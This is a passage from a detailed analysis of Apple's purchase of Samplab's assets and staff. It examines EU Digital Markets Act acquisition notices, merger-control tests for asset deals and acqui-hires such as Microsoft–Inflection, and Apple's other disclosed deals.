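The 2023 total is a poor measure of how many companies the gatekeepers were buying, because the Commission designated the first gatekeepers only that September and the count covers less than four months. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is more meaningful, but some of it may come from more cautious reporting. According to the staff document, gatekeepers have sent several notices about deals that they did not consider concentrations, including acqui-hires. The Commission encourages them to do this when in doubt. The number of deals that gatekeepers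 legally had to report is therefore probably somewhat lower than the number of notices.

AI deals were common in 2025, though the Commission has not published a count. Its annual report describes a "prevalence" of transactions focusing on AI, and the staff document says AI was the focus of the vast majority. According to the annual report, several notices in both 2024 and 2025 concerned acqui-hires, such as Google's deal with Upollo and Amazon's with Pixwise. Apple's Samplab deal fits both patterns, since Apple wanted both technology and people from an AI company.

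### Whether the disclosure is useful

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts the published information on acquisitions among the DMA's successes, because it lets anyone from researchers to regulators follow the market. Laid out in full, the argument for Article 14 has four premises:

1. Gatekeepers buy companies that are too small for merger review but could still matter for competition.
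2. Without a special duty to report, regulators would miss many of these deals or hear of them too late.
3. Regulators can do something useful with the information.
4. Publishing part of it makes gatekeepers more accountable to everyone else.

The usual worry about small deals is the "killer acquisition", in which a large company buys a possible competitor and shuts its product down. Wolters Kluwer's commentary is sceptical about how much evidence there is for this in digital markets. Samplab's service ended three months after the deal, which would fit either a killer acquisition or a plan to build the technology into Logic Pro. In the second case, musicians might still get note-level editing from Apple. To tell which it was, a regulator would want to know how far the products overlapped and why Apple was buying, and both questions are on the Commission's form.

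This premise is hard to dispute if it means only that a few small deals could be harmful and that regulators need information to tell which ones.

Samplab is good evidence that regulators would miss some acquisitions without Article 14. Neither company announced the deal, and it was almost certainly too small for an EU merger filing. Someone might have noticed that Samplab's website redirected to Apple's, but only after the deal was finished. Because of Article 14, the Commission had the information in June, while the deal was still a plan.

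Some of the deals in the 55 notices would have become public anyway through company announcements or press reports. The Commission doesn't say how many would not have, so it is harder to tell how much the notices add to public knowledge overall.

Article 14 of the DMA gives the Commission no power to approve, delay or block an acquisition. Article 18 allows a temporary ban on acquisitions, but only after "systematic non-compliance", which normally means at least three formal findings within eight years that the company broke the DMA's main conduct rules. The company must also have kept or strengthened its position as a gatekeeper, and the ban could cover only the services affected by the violations. By April 2026 Apple had one such finding against it, for restricting app developers who wanted to direct customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store. Even if Apple had three, a ban based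 on App Store rules seems unlikely to cover a purchase of music software.

Supporters can reply that Article 14 leaves merger decisions to merger law and is meant to inform the authorities that apply it. National authorities can check whether a deal falls under their own merger rules, and in some cases they can ask the Commission to examine it. They may also be able to rely on the 2023 *Towercast* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority can apply the rules against abuse of a dominant position to an acquisition that escaped merger review. Wolters Kluwer's commentary suggests that Article 14 notices could prompt such cases, though an authority would have to meet the demanding standard of proving that the deal substantially impeded competition.

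Merger review is also only one purpose of Article 14. The DMA's preamble lists three others, none of which requires a power to block deals: helping the Commission review which companies count as gatekeepers, keeping its list of core platform services up to date, and following broader trends in digital markets.

The reply works in principle, but there is little public evidence of results. The staff document calls the information "very valuable", and its main example is that the notices confirmed gatekeepers' growing interest in AI, which supported the Commission's decision to consult on AI in its review. Its discussion of Article 14 names no deal that an authority reviewed, changed or stopped because of a notice. Such cases may exist, or the notices may have shown that most of these deals were harmless. So far, there is stronger evidence that Article 14 helps the Commission watch the market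 than that it helps anyone intervene.

AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, criticized the same gap from the opposite side when the DMA was still a proposal, arguing that a broad duty to report acquisitions did not belong in a law outside the merger control system. The duty does burden gatekeepers, who have to report many deals on which no authority will ever take a decision. But for a company of Apple's size, filling in a four-page template about a small purchase is little work, even with the template's extra questions.

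The four-month delay does the most to limit what the public gains from the list. Samplab's customers lost the product a month before they could learn from the list that Apple had bought some of the company's assets. Competing developers could not learn of the deal from the list any sooner, so any who would have thought it harmed competition had no reason to tell a regulator until it was too late for their evidence to influence the decision.

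The Commission defends the delay on the grounds that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting business secrets and that the delay does not apply to regulators. Both points are fair. A buyer may have good reasons not to reveal a new line of work before it has hired the people for it. But the names of the two companies do not obviously need protection for as long as the price or the technical details do. The Commission has not publicly explained why the delay should be four months rather than, say, two.

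The thin summaries can be defended in a similar way, because regulators receive the full notice and the public version only has to be a starting point. Sometimes it is a good one. MacRumors used the invrs.io notice and a LinkedIn profile to identify the company's founder as the employee Apple was hiring. Similar research on Samplab didn't reveal the price, the assets or the number of hires. Readers of the list can see that Apple made a deal, but they can't judge from the entry whether it was important.

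### Penalties for not reporting

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 1% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year for failing to report a deal, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about it. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Apple's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $416 billion, so the maximum fine based on that year would be about $4.2 billion. The limit for breaking the DMA's main conduct rules is 10% of worldwide turnover.

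The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, but not directly for a missing Article 14 notice. It would first have to issue a formal decision requiring the information, and could then impose the penalties if the company did not comply. A missing notice also would not count towards the three findings needed for a temporary ban on acquisitions, because those findings concern other articles.

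The April 2026 review mentions two fines under the DMA, one for Apple and one for Meta, neither of which was about Article 14. Gatekeepers may be reporting every deal they should, or the Commission may not have found the ones they left out, since the list depends on the gatekeepers' own reports.

Gatekeepers report doubtful cases partly because a notice costs little, while the fine for wrongly failing to send one could exceed the price of the acquisition. The Samplab notice is therefore weak evidence that Apple considered the deal a concentration, since Apple may have reported it just to be safe.

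### No change after the 2026 review

The Commission published its first full review of the DMA on 28 April 2026, about seven weeks before the reported date of the Samplab deal. It concluded that the law "does not need to be revised", so it proposed no amendment to Article 14. The staff document also describes the template for acquisition notices as fit for purpose, with no need to change it "at this stage". It defends the four-month delay and does not propose a shorter one.

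In the review, the Commission promises more transparency, mainly about how gatekeepers comply with the DMA's conduct rules and what they discuss with the Commission. It also says it will consider changing the template for reports on how gatekeepers profile consumers. On acquisitions, it says only that it will keep monitoring the notices and remains open to discussion with gatekeepers and others.

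## Buying assets and hiring staff instead of buying the company

A company that wants the technology or the staff of a smaller one has four main ways to get them:

- In a share purchase, the buyer pays the owners for their shares and gets the whole company.
- In an asset purchase, the buyer pays the company for chosen things it owns. The buyer can also offer jobs to some of the staff, as Apple did.
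- In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer hires much of the staff and pays for permission to use the technology, which the smaller company keeps. Microsoft made a deal of this type with the AI company Inflection in 2024.
- In simple hiring, the buyer recruits people and gets no rights to their old employer's technology.

| | Share purchase | Asset purchase | Licence and hiring | Hiring alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
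| Code and patents | Stay in the company, which the buyer now owns | Go to the buyer if the contract lists them | Stay with the seller, but the buyer may use them | Stay with the old employer, and the buyer may not use them |
| Contracts | Usually continue, though some let the other party leave when the owner changes | Go to the buyer only if it wants them, usually with the other party's consent | Stay with the seller | Stay with the old employer |
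| Debts | Stay in the company, so the buyer bears them indirectly | Usually stay with the seller | Stay with the seller | Stay with the old employer |
| Customers | Keep the same supplier | Go to the buyer only if it takes over their contracts | Stay with the seller, which may have too few people left to serve them | Stay with the old employer, which may have the same problem |
| Employees | Keep the same employer | Accept a job offer, or move automatically with a business | Resign and sign new contracts | Resign and sign new contracts |

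These are the usual outcomes, but the contract and national law can change them. In Switzerland, for example, when an employer transfers a business or part of one, its employees automatically move to the buyer unless they refuse. The Samplab notice instead describes job offers to certain employees. This could mean Apple did not regard the deal as a business transfer under Swiss employment law, but it may just be Apple's standard wording.

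### Why Apple may have preferred to buy assets

With an asset purchase, Apple could take the code and leave behind Samplab's subscriptions, unpaid bills and any old legal disputes. It also had less to investigate, because a buyer of shares has to look for problems anywhere in the company's past.

Rights holders, for example, may later claim that an AI company trained its models on their recordings without permission. If Apple bought the company's shares, it would own the company facing the claim, but if it bought only assets, a claim about past training would usually stay with the seller. Apple could still face a new claim if it used the same model. No such claim against Samplab has been reported.

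Buying the assets also gave Apple more than a licence might have, because under a non-exclusive licence Samplab could have licensed the same code to a competitor. If Apple had only hired the founders, they could not legally have brought the code with them, because it presumably belonged to their company.

The main drawback of an asset purchase is the paperwork, since the parties have to list the assets and get consent for each contract they transfer. That is probably not much work for a company with at most about ten employees. MacRumors' *Apple's Next Acquisition Revealed* (2026) reported that Apple also used an asset purchase for invrs.io, a one-person company.

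Avoiding merger review is a less likely motive. EU merger law covers purchases of both shares and assets, and Samplab was almost certainly too small to require a merger filing either way.

The form of the deal affects how the founders are paid. In a share purchase, the money goes straight to the shareholders. In an asset purchase, it goes to the company, which has to pay its debts and taxes before it can distribute the rest. Swiss residents pay income tax on dividends but generally not on private gains from selling shares, so Fritsche and Hutter might have preferred to sell their shares. That would make it more likely that the asset purchase was Apple's idea. However, they kept the company, now called Quitten GmbH, and can use it for something else.

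Outside investors can do badly in such deals because a buyer that mainly wants the staff can offer much of the money as salaries and bonuses, which investors do not share. Samplab apparently had no outside owners, so this conflict would not have arisen. Employees who receive no offer from the buyer stay with a company that has sold its main product, and they may soon lose their jobs. It is not known whether Samplab had any such employees.

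### When an asset purchase is a concentration

A deal is a concentration only if it brings a lasting change of control. Under Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2004), the buyer can gain control by buying shares or assets, by contract or "by any other means". Control means being able to exercise decisive influence, and owning a business's assets or having the right to use them can be enough.

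A company that buys a competitor's old office furniture has not merged with it, so the definition needs a limit. The Commission set one in its guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union (2008). Assets count only if they form a business with a market presence and a turnover that clearly belongs to it. The guidance applies this rule to several kinds of assets that a software company might sell:

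- Brands, patents or copyrights can be enough by themselves if they constitute a business with turnover.
- A customer base can be enough if its transfer also transfers such a business.
- Licences without other assets can be enough only if they are exclusive, at least in a certain territory, and the activity that earns the money moves with them.
- A non-exclusive licence is never enough on its own.

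The guidance is less helpful on hiring, though its passage on outsourcing includes "relevant personnel" in the know-how that a buyer needs to provide a service. The guidance also treats several transactions as one if none would have happened without the others. Apple described its asset purchase and job offers in one notice, so a regulator would probably assess them together.

In its May 2026 annual report on the DMA, the European Commission wrote that acqui-hires typically involve hiring agreements for key staff but do not always include shares or assets, and that deciding whether they are concentrations "requires a case-by-case analysis". This gives companies little certainty in advance, but a simple rule would be easy to avoid. If only deals that included a patent counted as concentrations, for example, a buyer could leave the patents out of the deal.

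### Applying the test to Samplab

Apple presumably owns the assets permanently, so any change of control was lasting. Samplab was also a business with a market presence, because it still had paying subscribers in June 2026. The difficult part of the test is deciding whether Apple took over that business or only pieces of it.

The deal was probably a concentration if Apple bought the note editor's code and models along with the Samplab name and hired the founders, because it would then have had most of what it needed to run the service. It probably was not a concentration if Apple bought only the domain and some experimental code and hired one engineer. The redirected website is consistent with either.

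Samplab refunded its customers and closed the service, so Apple apparently took over no subscriptions. Apple could argue that it gained no turnover and bought no business, but this argument is weak if the assets could have supported the service. The guidance defines control by what the buyer is able to do, even if the buyer never does it. Otherwise a buyer could escape the test by closing the product, and a killer acquisition would never count as a concentration.

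The timing is also unclear, because Samplab kept its service running for three months after the reported date of the deal. Either Apple received the software later, or it let Samplab keep using it over the summer.

To decide whether the deal was a concentration, a regulator would need the list of assets, any agreement about their use after the sale, and the number and roles of the people Apple hired. On the public evidence, it seems somewhat more likely than not that it was, mainly because Samplab gave up its whole business soon after the deal. But Samplab might have done that only because its founders were leaving for Apple.

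### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection was a US start-up that had developed its own large AI model and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it was hiring two of Inflection's three co-founders. It also offered jobs to most of the staff and obtained a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection reportedly waived any legal right to object to the hiring. It stayed a separate company but said it would shift its focus to an "AI studio" for corporate customers. These details come mainly from a Commission statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced.

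Microsoft argued to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that its deal with Inflection was not a merger, according to an article on Mondaq. It said the employees had chosen to resign and sign individual contracts, and the assets were merely "factors of production". The argument has some merit, because employees can leave Microsoft just as they left Inflection, so Microsoft does not control them as it controls a patent it owns. The licence could not have been enough to make the deal a merger either, because it was non-exclusive.

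Even so, three authorities classified the deal as a merger. The Commission found that it involved all the assets needed to transfer Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots to Microsoft. The licence alone could not have done that, so the staff must have been decisive. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, reached a similar conclusion in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), calling the deal a "de facto takeover". It had also examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection's shareholders, so it did not treat the hiring as a series of separate job changes.

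The British authority, the CMA, went furthest. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, a summary of its decision, the CMA said that acquiring a team with relevant know-how may count as a merger "even without further assets". It reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless people keep developing it, so the development team is the core of the business. It also found that, at Microsoft, the team could continue Inflection's earlier plans for consumer products.

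Apple's deal is a clearer case than Microsoft's as an asset purchase, because Apple bought assets outright. It is a less clear case of hiring a team, since Microsoft hired almost all the staff, while Apple's notice mentions only "certain" employees. It is also not known whether those employees are continuing their earlier work at Apple.

### Why the Commission and Germany did not review the deal

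Inflection's turnover was too low for an EU merger filing, and the Commission cannot investigate such deals on its own initiative, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains. It needed a referral under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets a member state ask the Commission to examine a merger below the EU thresholds if the deal affects trade within the EU's single market and threatens to significantly affect competition in that state.

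In July 2024, the Commission concluded that the Inflection deal met these conditions. It invited member states to refer the deal, and seven did.

On 3 September 2024, before the Commission had decided on the requests, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another deal. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, had bought Grail, which develops cancer tests. The Commission had reviewed the purchase at the request of countries that could not review it under their own laws. The court held that the Commission had no jurisdiction to do so, as Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* (2024) reports. It also held that the Commission may not encourage national authorities to make such requests, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024). All seven countries in the pending case withdrew their requests, and the Commission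 closed it without a decision.

The ruling makes merger control more predictable, because companies can check national thresholds before they sign. But turnover is a poor guide to the importance of a young company. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, made this point in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, when it withdrew its request.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can also review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany. The Inflection deal exceeded that value, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users, so the authority closed the case in November 2024. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) infers that the authority counted all of Inflection's turnover because the staff and agreements made up its entire competitive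 potential.

The CMA could review the Inflection deal because UK law has a test based on market share. It counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's activities, which gave Microsoft and Inflection together more than 25% of UK visits to chatbot websites. Inflection contributed no more than five percentage points of that. The CMA cleared the deal after its initial review, finding that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, put little competitive pressure on other chatbots and had largely been unable to gain or keep users.

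ACM, by contrast, had written that Inflection's user base "substantially grew in a short period of time". The two statements could refer to different periods, but the CMA's finding deserves more weight because the CMA had examined the companies' internal documents and heard from competitors, while ACM never got the investigation it wanted.

### What has changed since the Illumina ruling

Member states can partly close the gap with a call-in power, which lets a competition authority demand a review of a deal below the normal thresholds. ACM has asked for one. Italy already had one and used it in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai to the Commission, which approved the deal that December.

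The Illumina ruling also left countries without merger control able to refer deals to the European Commission. Luxembourg is one of them, and the EU's General Court has confirmed that the Commission can in principle accept its requests, according to the Commission's *Brasserie Nationale and Munhowen v Commission*. Luxembourg, or a country with a call-in power, might therefore have been able to refer the Samplab deal. The referring country would have had to show that the deal threatened to significantly harm competition on its own territory, which would be hard with such a small company.

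In Germany, Bundeskartellamt president Andreas Mundt proposed lowering the deal-value threshold from €400 million to €300 million. According to Noerr's *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*, he also wanted to count a company's potential or future operations in Germany, a change that could have brought the Inflection deal under review. The lower threshold would make no difference to the Samplab deal unless Apple paid an extraordinary price for a company of Samplab's size.

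On 7 December 2026, the Commission adopted new merger guidelines for deals notified from 1 January 2027. They contain its first guidance on killer acquisitions and an "Innovation Shield" for some mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). Under the draft version of the shield, described in Chambers' *Draft merger guidelines out*, mergers involving start-ups or small innovators would in principle be unlikely to raise concerns if they met certain criteria, including enough independent research and development.

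The guidelines concern how the Commission judges the mergers it reviews. They do not lower the turnover thresholds, so another purchase as small as Samplab would normally still go unreviewed.

In June 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured its deal with Inflection to avoid a merger review.

### Whether such deals harm competition

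ACM was concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new competitor, leaving customers with fewer options. With Samplab, musicians who do not use Apple's software are most likely to lose out. Samplab's home page showed that the plugin also worked in Ableton Live and FL Studio, which compete with Apple's Logic Pro. If Apple adds the technology only to its own programs, Ableton Live and FL Studio users will lose the tool.

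How much the deal harms competition depends partly on whether Samplab would have survived without Apple, which is hard to judge because its finances are not public. It also depends on whether others can replace what Samplab offered. Musicians could already use Melodyne, and other developers can build on the published research on finding and separating notes. Losing Samplab therefore probably did limited damage to the market as a whole, though it may have mattered a lot to some of its users.

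The usual defence of small acquisitions is that few start-ups become large enough for a stock market listing, so most founders who want to cash out have to sell to another company. If regulators made such sales much harder, fewer people might start companies or invest in them. This is a strong argument against banning large companies from buying small ones, but a weaker one against reviewing some of the deals, because founders could still sell to a smaller buyer, or to a large one after the review, though perhaps for less money.

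*Mergers in the Digital Economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) examined 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017, and found that the buyers shut down most of the products. Gautier and Lamesch took this to mean that the buyers mainly wanted technology, staff or intellectual property for their own products, and they found only one possible killer acquisition. The end of Samplab's service is therefore weak evidence that Apple wanted to remove a competitor.

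Killer acquisitions seem to be more common in the drug industry. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) estimated that they made up 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample. After a sale, researchers can often use public records to check whether the new owner continues to develop a drug. Software is harder to follow because a buyer can close a product and reuse its code without telling anyone. Gautier and Lamesch may therefore have missed cases besides the one they found.

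## Apple's other deals disclosed in the same way

Many Apple deals have become public through the European Commission's list, and most, like the Samplab deal, involve a small company, some of its assets or rights, and some of its people. The table compares Samplab with 13 of them. Most of the 2026 details come from *Apple Acquisition*, MacRumors' running archive of such stories. The main sources for 2025 are two journalists at the regulatory news service MLex, Comte (2025) and Boyce (2025), in *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators*. Where the day of publication is unclear, the table gives the day of the first press report. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

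| Company | What it made | What Apple took or may take | Notified | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointable | AI technology | Certain assets, certain North American staff | – | 5 May 2025 | – |
| TrueMeeting | Digital avatars for meetings | Assets and staff | January 2025 | 26 May 2025 | About 4 months |
| WhyLabs | AI monitoring | Staff | – | 26 May 2025 | – |
| invrs.io | AI-guided design of optical parts | Its only employee, certain assets | October 2025 | 25 February 2026 | About 4 months |
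| Patchflyer | Color.io, a colour-grading tool | Its founder, certain assets | January 2026 | 11 May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Animato | Avatars for video chats and AI tutoring | Right to hire certain staff, non-exclusive licence, patent applications | 19 January 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 4 months |
| Rabbit 3 Times | Play, an app design tool | Certain assets, right to hire certain staff | February 2026 | 29 June 2026 | About 4 months |
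| SigScalr | SigLens, a tool for monitoring software | Certain assets and staff | March 2026 | 13 July 2026 | About 4 months |
| PlasmaSolve | Simulations of plasma-based manufacturing | All of its shares, certain staff | – | 3 August 2026 | – |
| Sonera | – | – | 8 May 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Huxe | Personal AI audio briefings | Right to hire certain staff, non-exclusive licence | 9 June 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 4 months |
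| Samplab | Note-level audio editor | Certain assets, certain staff | 17 June 2026 | 19 October 2026 | 4 months and 2 days |
| Ascend.io | Data automation and AI agents | Right to hire certain staff, non-exclusive licence, certain patents | 30 June 2026 | 30 October 2026 | 4 months |
| PromptAI | Computer vision | Probably staff, with a licence or assets | – | – | – |

Ascend.io is the latest Apple entry known from press coverage up to early December 2026, but the table may not be complete. Apple also bought Kuzu, a Canadian maker of database software, in October 2025, and the news came out the following February. That delay fits the pattern, but MacRumors does not say whether AppleInsider, which spotted the deal, found it on the Commission's list.

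### How long each deal stayed hidden

The Commission seems to publish entries almost as soon as its four-month minimum wait ends. The entries for Animato, Sonera, Huxe and Ascend.io each appeared exactly four months after the date in the table. Samplab's took two days longer because of a weekend.

This regularity is further evidence that 17 June is the date Apple notified the Commission about Samplab, not the date of the deal. Journalists do not always distinguish between the two. For Huxe, *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe* (Bergmann, 2026) says Apple made the agreement on 9 June, but *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»* (Rechsteiner, 2026) gives 9 June as the day Apple informed the Commission. For Ascend.io, *Datenanalyse* (Bergmann, 2026) repeats AppleInsider's deal date of 30 June, exactly four months before the entry appeared.

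The 30 June date for Ascend.io is therefore probably the date of Apple's notice too. PlasmaSolve's entry appeared on Monday 3 August, so by the same reasoning Apple probably sent that notice in the first three days of April.

Some of Apple's earlier deals took longer than four months to become public. In August 2020, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Apple had bought Camerai, a photography start-up, about a year and a half earlier. Apple had still made no official statement, according to MacRumors.

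### The deals most like Samplab's

The Huxe deal is the closest to Samplab's in time and subject. Apple apparently reported the two deals eight days apart, and both companies used AI for audio, though for different purposes. Huxe's app generated spoken briefings from a user's email and calendar, and podcasts on topics the user chose. Mendes (2026) explains in *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers* that Huxe's three founders had worked on NotebookLM, Google's AI research tool.

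Apple got less from Huxe than from Samplab. It may offer jobs to certain employees, but it receives only a non-exclusive licence to the intellectual property, which Huxe still owns.

It was doubtful that the Huxe deal counted as a concentration. The licence was non-exclusive, and Huxe no longer had an active service to transfer, having closed its app on 28 May, 12 days before the notice. Apple reported the deal anyway, which suggests that it reports doubtful cases to be safe.

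The Play and SigScalr deals are the closest to the Samplab deal in legal form, since Apple also acquired certain assets and hired people in both. Apple had already given Play an Apple Design Award in 2025, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Acquires One of the Best App Design Tools Ever Made* (2026).

Under its deal with Animato, Apple may hire certain employees and use the company's intellectual property non-exclusively, and it also acquires Animato's patent applications, according to MacRumors' *Apple Taps Virtual Avatar Firm Animato's Expertise and Intellectual Property* (2026). Road to VR's *Apple Acquires Key Talent & Patents Behind AI Avatar Company ‘Animato’* dates the filing to 19 January. Animato's founder, Francesco Rossi, spent seven years at Apple before starting the company in 2022, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Apple*.

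A licence would normally be enough to let Apple use Animato's inventions. Owning the applications also prevents competitors from buying them and, if patent offices grant them, lets Apple stop others from using the inventions. According to ip fray's *Apple’s acqui-hire deal with AI avatar startup Animato includes patent applications*, Apple has not started a patent lawsuit in more than a decade except in retaliation. Apple is therefore more likely to want the applications for defence than to sue other avatar companies.

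Apple's notice about Ascend.io also mentions patents, while the one about Samplab does not. This omission is only weak evidence that patents were not central to the Samplab deal, since the phrase "certain assets" could include them.

In the smallest deal, with invrs.io, Apple hired the company's only employee. He appears to be Martin Schubert, who founded it in 2023 to develop AI-guided design, at first for optical technology used in data centres and in augmented and virtual reality. The company published open-source tools for photonics research and a public leaderboard for comparing designs, according to MacRumors. Apple probably mainly wanted Schubert himself, since anyone could already download those tools.

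Patchflyer was also a one-person company, but its product, Color.io, was much better known. Jonathan Ochmann built it alone, and more than 200,000 people used it, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s latest acquisition further confirms a new priority for the company*. Apple is evidently willing to do the paperwork for a company with one or two key people, so Samplab, which had two founders, was not an unusually small target.

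PlasmaSolve is the only deal in the table in which Apple bought the whole company. MacRumors' *Apple Acquiring Materials Science Company PlasmaSolve* (2026) first says that Apple agreed to acquire "certain assets", but the notice it quotes covers "the entire issued share capital". Some reports about Samplab made the opposite mistake and described an asset purchase as a takeover.

PlasmaSolve, a Czech company founded in 2016, makes software that simulates how thin metal coatings form. Apple has long used such coatings to protect iPhone casings from scratches. PlasmaSolve's website was still active when its entry appeared. Samplab, Huxe and Animato's video-calling app Call Annie had shut down by the time their entries appeared, and Ascend.io had announced on its website that it was winding down. This difference fits the structure of the deals, since PlasmaSolve was the only one of these companies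 that Apple bought whole, though Apple could still close it later.

### The exception of Q.ai

On 29 January 2026, Apple confirmed to Reuters that it had bought Q.ai, an Israeli start-up working on AI for audio. The Financial Times put the price at close to $2 billion. That would make Q.ai Apple's second-largest acquisition, after the headphone and music company Beats, which it bought for $3 billion in 2014.

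Q.ai and Samplab both worked on audio, but the deals have little else in common. Apple confirmed the Q.ai purchase and the press obtained an estimate of the price, but neither happened with Samplab. Apple has never published prices for the small deals in the table, but Q.ai may well have cost more than all of them combined. A reader judging Apple's priorities by its spending would therefore give Q.ai far more weight than any deal in the table.

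### Whether the deals form an AI strategy

Bergmann says Apple is on an AI shopping tour to make up for a slow start. In his article on Huxe, he adds that Apple has been deliberately buying expertise for months, sometimes for billions and sometimes quietly. If he is right, the Samplab purchase would be a small part of a larger plan.

The table supports this only partly. Leaving out Sonera, whose work and terms are unconfirmed, 13 deals remain:

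- Six are clearly AI deals: Pointable, WhyLabs, PromptAI, Animato, Huxe and Samplab.
- Three are AI deals only in a looser sense. TrueMeeting made avatars, invrs.io used AI to design optical parts, and Ascend.io had spent years automating data work before it added AI agents.
- Four have no obvious connection with AI: Patchflyer, Play, SigScalr and PlasmaSolve.

AI accounts for between six and nine of the 13 deals. That share isn't strong evidence of a special strategy, because AI was also common among all gatekeepers' reported deals in 2025. Many software start-ups now use AI in some way, so a company that bought them for unrelated reasons would still make many AI deals.

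From 2016 to 2020, Apple bought more AI companies than any other company did, ahead of Accenture, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData that MacRumors reported in 2021. The recent deals could be part of the same pattern.

The legal forms also vary. Seven of the 13 deals were asset purchases with hiring: Pointable, TrueMeeting, invrs.io, Patchflyer, Play, SigScalr and Samplab. Animato, Huxe and Ascend.io combined hiring with a licence, and PlasmaSolve was a share purchase. Boyce describes the WhyLabs deal as hiring alone, though ip fray groups it and PromptAI with deals that also involved licences or assets. Apple hired staff, or obtained the right to hire them, in every deal with known terms, so a wish for skilled people links the deals more consistently than AI does.

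None of the 13 has a publicly confirmed connection to a released Apple feature. The press has made plausible guesses, such as Animato's work improving Personas, the realistic avatars on Apple's Vision Pro headset. Pixelmator, an earlier reported deal, is a much clearer success because Apple now offers the company's image editor, Pixelmator Pro, as one of its own apps.

The lack of features is only weak evidence against a strategy. Several of the deals are less than a year old, and some of the technology may never be visible to customers. AppleInsider's *AI data handling firm Ascend.io acquired by Apple* (2026) notes that Ascend.io works on company data management, not a consumer product. SigLens would also be most useful inside Apple. MacRumors' *Apple Acquiring SigScalr* (2026) describes it as a way to analyse logs and other records from software on a massive scale.

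9to5Mac suggests a different priority, creative software. Apple launched Creator Studio, a subscription bundle of its professional apps, in early 2026. 9to5Mac connects it with Apple's purchases of Pixelmator, Color.io and MotionVFX, a maker of effects and templates for video editors. Samplab fits this explanation at least as well as it fits an AI strategy, since it made an AI-based tool for musicians. But a focus on creative software doesn't explain the purchases of PlasmaSolve, SigScalr or Ascend.io.

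The deals look more like purchases by several Apple teams for their own needs than parts of a single plan. Some suit creative apps, some suit avatars and others suit Apple's internal systems. Apple may still have a general policy of adding AI to its products, which some of these deals would serve. To show that one plan connected the deals, outsiders would need to know which teams requested them and where the new employees went, and Apple has disclosed neither.

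Apple's leadership has described its acquisitions in similarly broad terms. Tim Cook, as chief executive, told analysts on an earnings call in July 2025 that Apple had bought about seven companies so far that year, that not all of them worked on AI, and that Apple was open to acquisitions that would speed up its plans. He spoke before most of the deals in the table, so his remarks do not explain the Samplab purchase in particular.

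### Whether Apple is buying more companies

Apple's deals have become more visible. Digital Competition (2025), a consultancy whose clients include Amazon, counted 28 acquisitions that gatekeepers had reported under the DMA by September 2025, two years after Apple became a gatekeeper. Ten were Apple's, more than any other gatekeeper's. At least 11 more Apple deals, including PromptAI, followed in the 14 months to the end of October 2026.

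Some of this apparent sharp increase may come from more cautious reporting. If Apple left out doubtful cases like Huxe in 2023 and 2024, the number of entries would have grown even without more deals. Because of the four-month delay, the Commission also could not have published anything for several months of the first two years.

Comparison with the years before 2023 is even harder because no such list existed. Journalists found some acquisitions through sources, LinkedIn profiles or websites that suddenly closed, and they presumably missed others. It is therefore unclear whether Apple is buying more small companies than it did ten years ago or the public is hearing about more of them.

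The list also covers only deals in the digital sector that Apple considers reportable or chooses to report, so it leaves out ordinary recruitment, however many people Apple hires from one company. It is four months behind, so in early December 2026 it should contain notices sent up to early August.

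## Whether the purchase was meant for Logic Pro

Most reports about the deal expected Samplab's technology to end up in Logic Pro. AppleInsider wrote on 19 October 2026 that Apple would probably use it to extend the program's stem separation and to add editing of single notes in chords. Cattafesta (2026) made the same connection that day in *Logic Pro*, an article for a French Apple news site, and 杨 repeated AppleInsider's expectation for Chinese readers. None of them quotes anyone at Apple, so their agreement adds little evidence about Apple's plans.

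The inference behind these reports has four premises:

1. Apple sells music software that already separates stems.
2. Samplab could do something useful that this software could not.
3. The assets Apple bought include the technology for doing it.
4. Apple intends to release that technology in Logic Pro.

Apple's and Samplab's own documents support the first two premises. The last two are reasonable assumptions, but the conclusion needs both to be true. To use illustrative figures, someone who gives premise 3 a probability of 80%, and premise 4 a probability of 70% if premise 3 holds, should give the conclusion a probability of 56% (0.8 × 0.7), which is not far from even.

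### What Logic Pro could do before the deal

In May 2024, Apple introduced Stem Splitter, which separated a recording into drums, bass, vocals and other instruments, according to MacRumors' *Apple Introduces Logic Pro 2 With New AI Features* (2024). A year later, version 11.2 added separate stems for guitar and piano, according to Apple's *Logic Pro for Mac 11 release notes*. Guitars and pianos play many of a song's chords, so this brought Logic Pro closer to what Samplab did, but it still didn't separate the notes within each chord.

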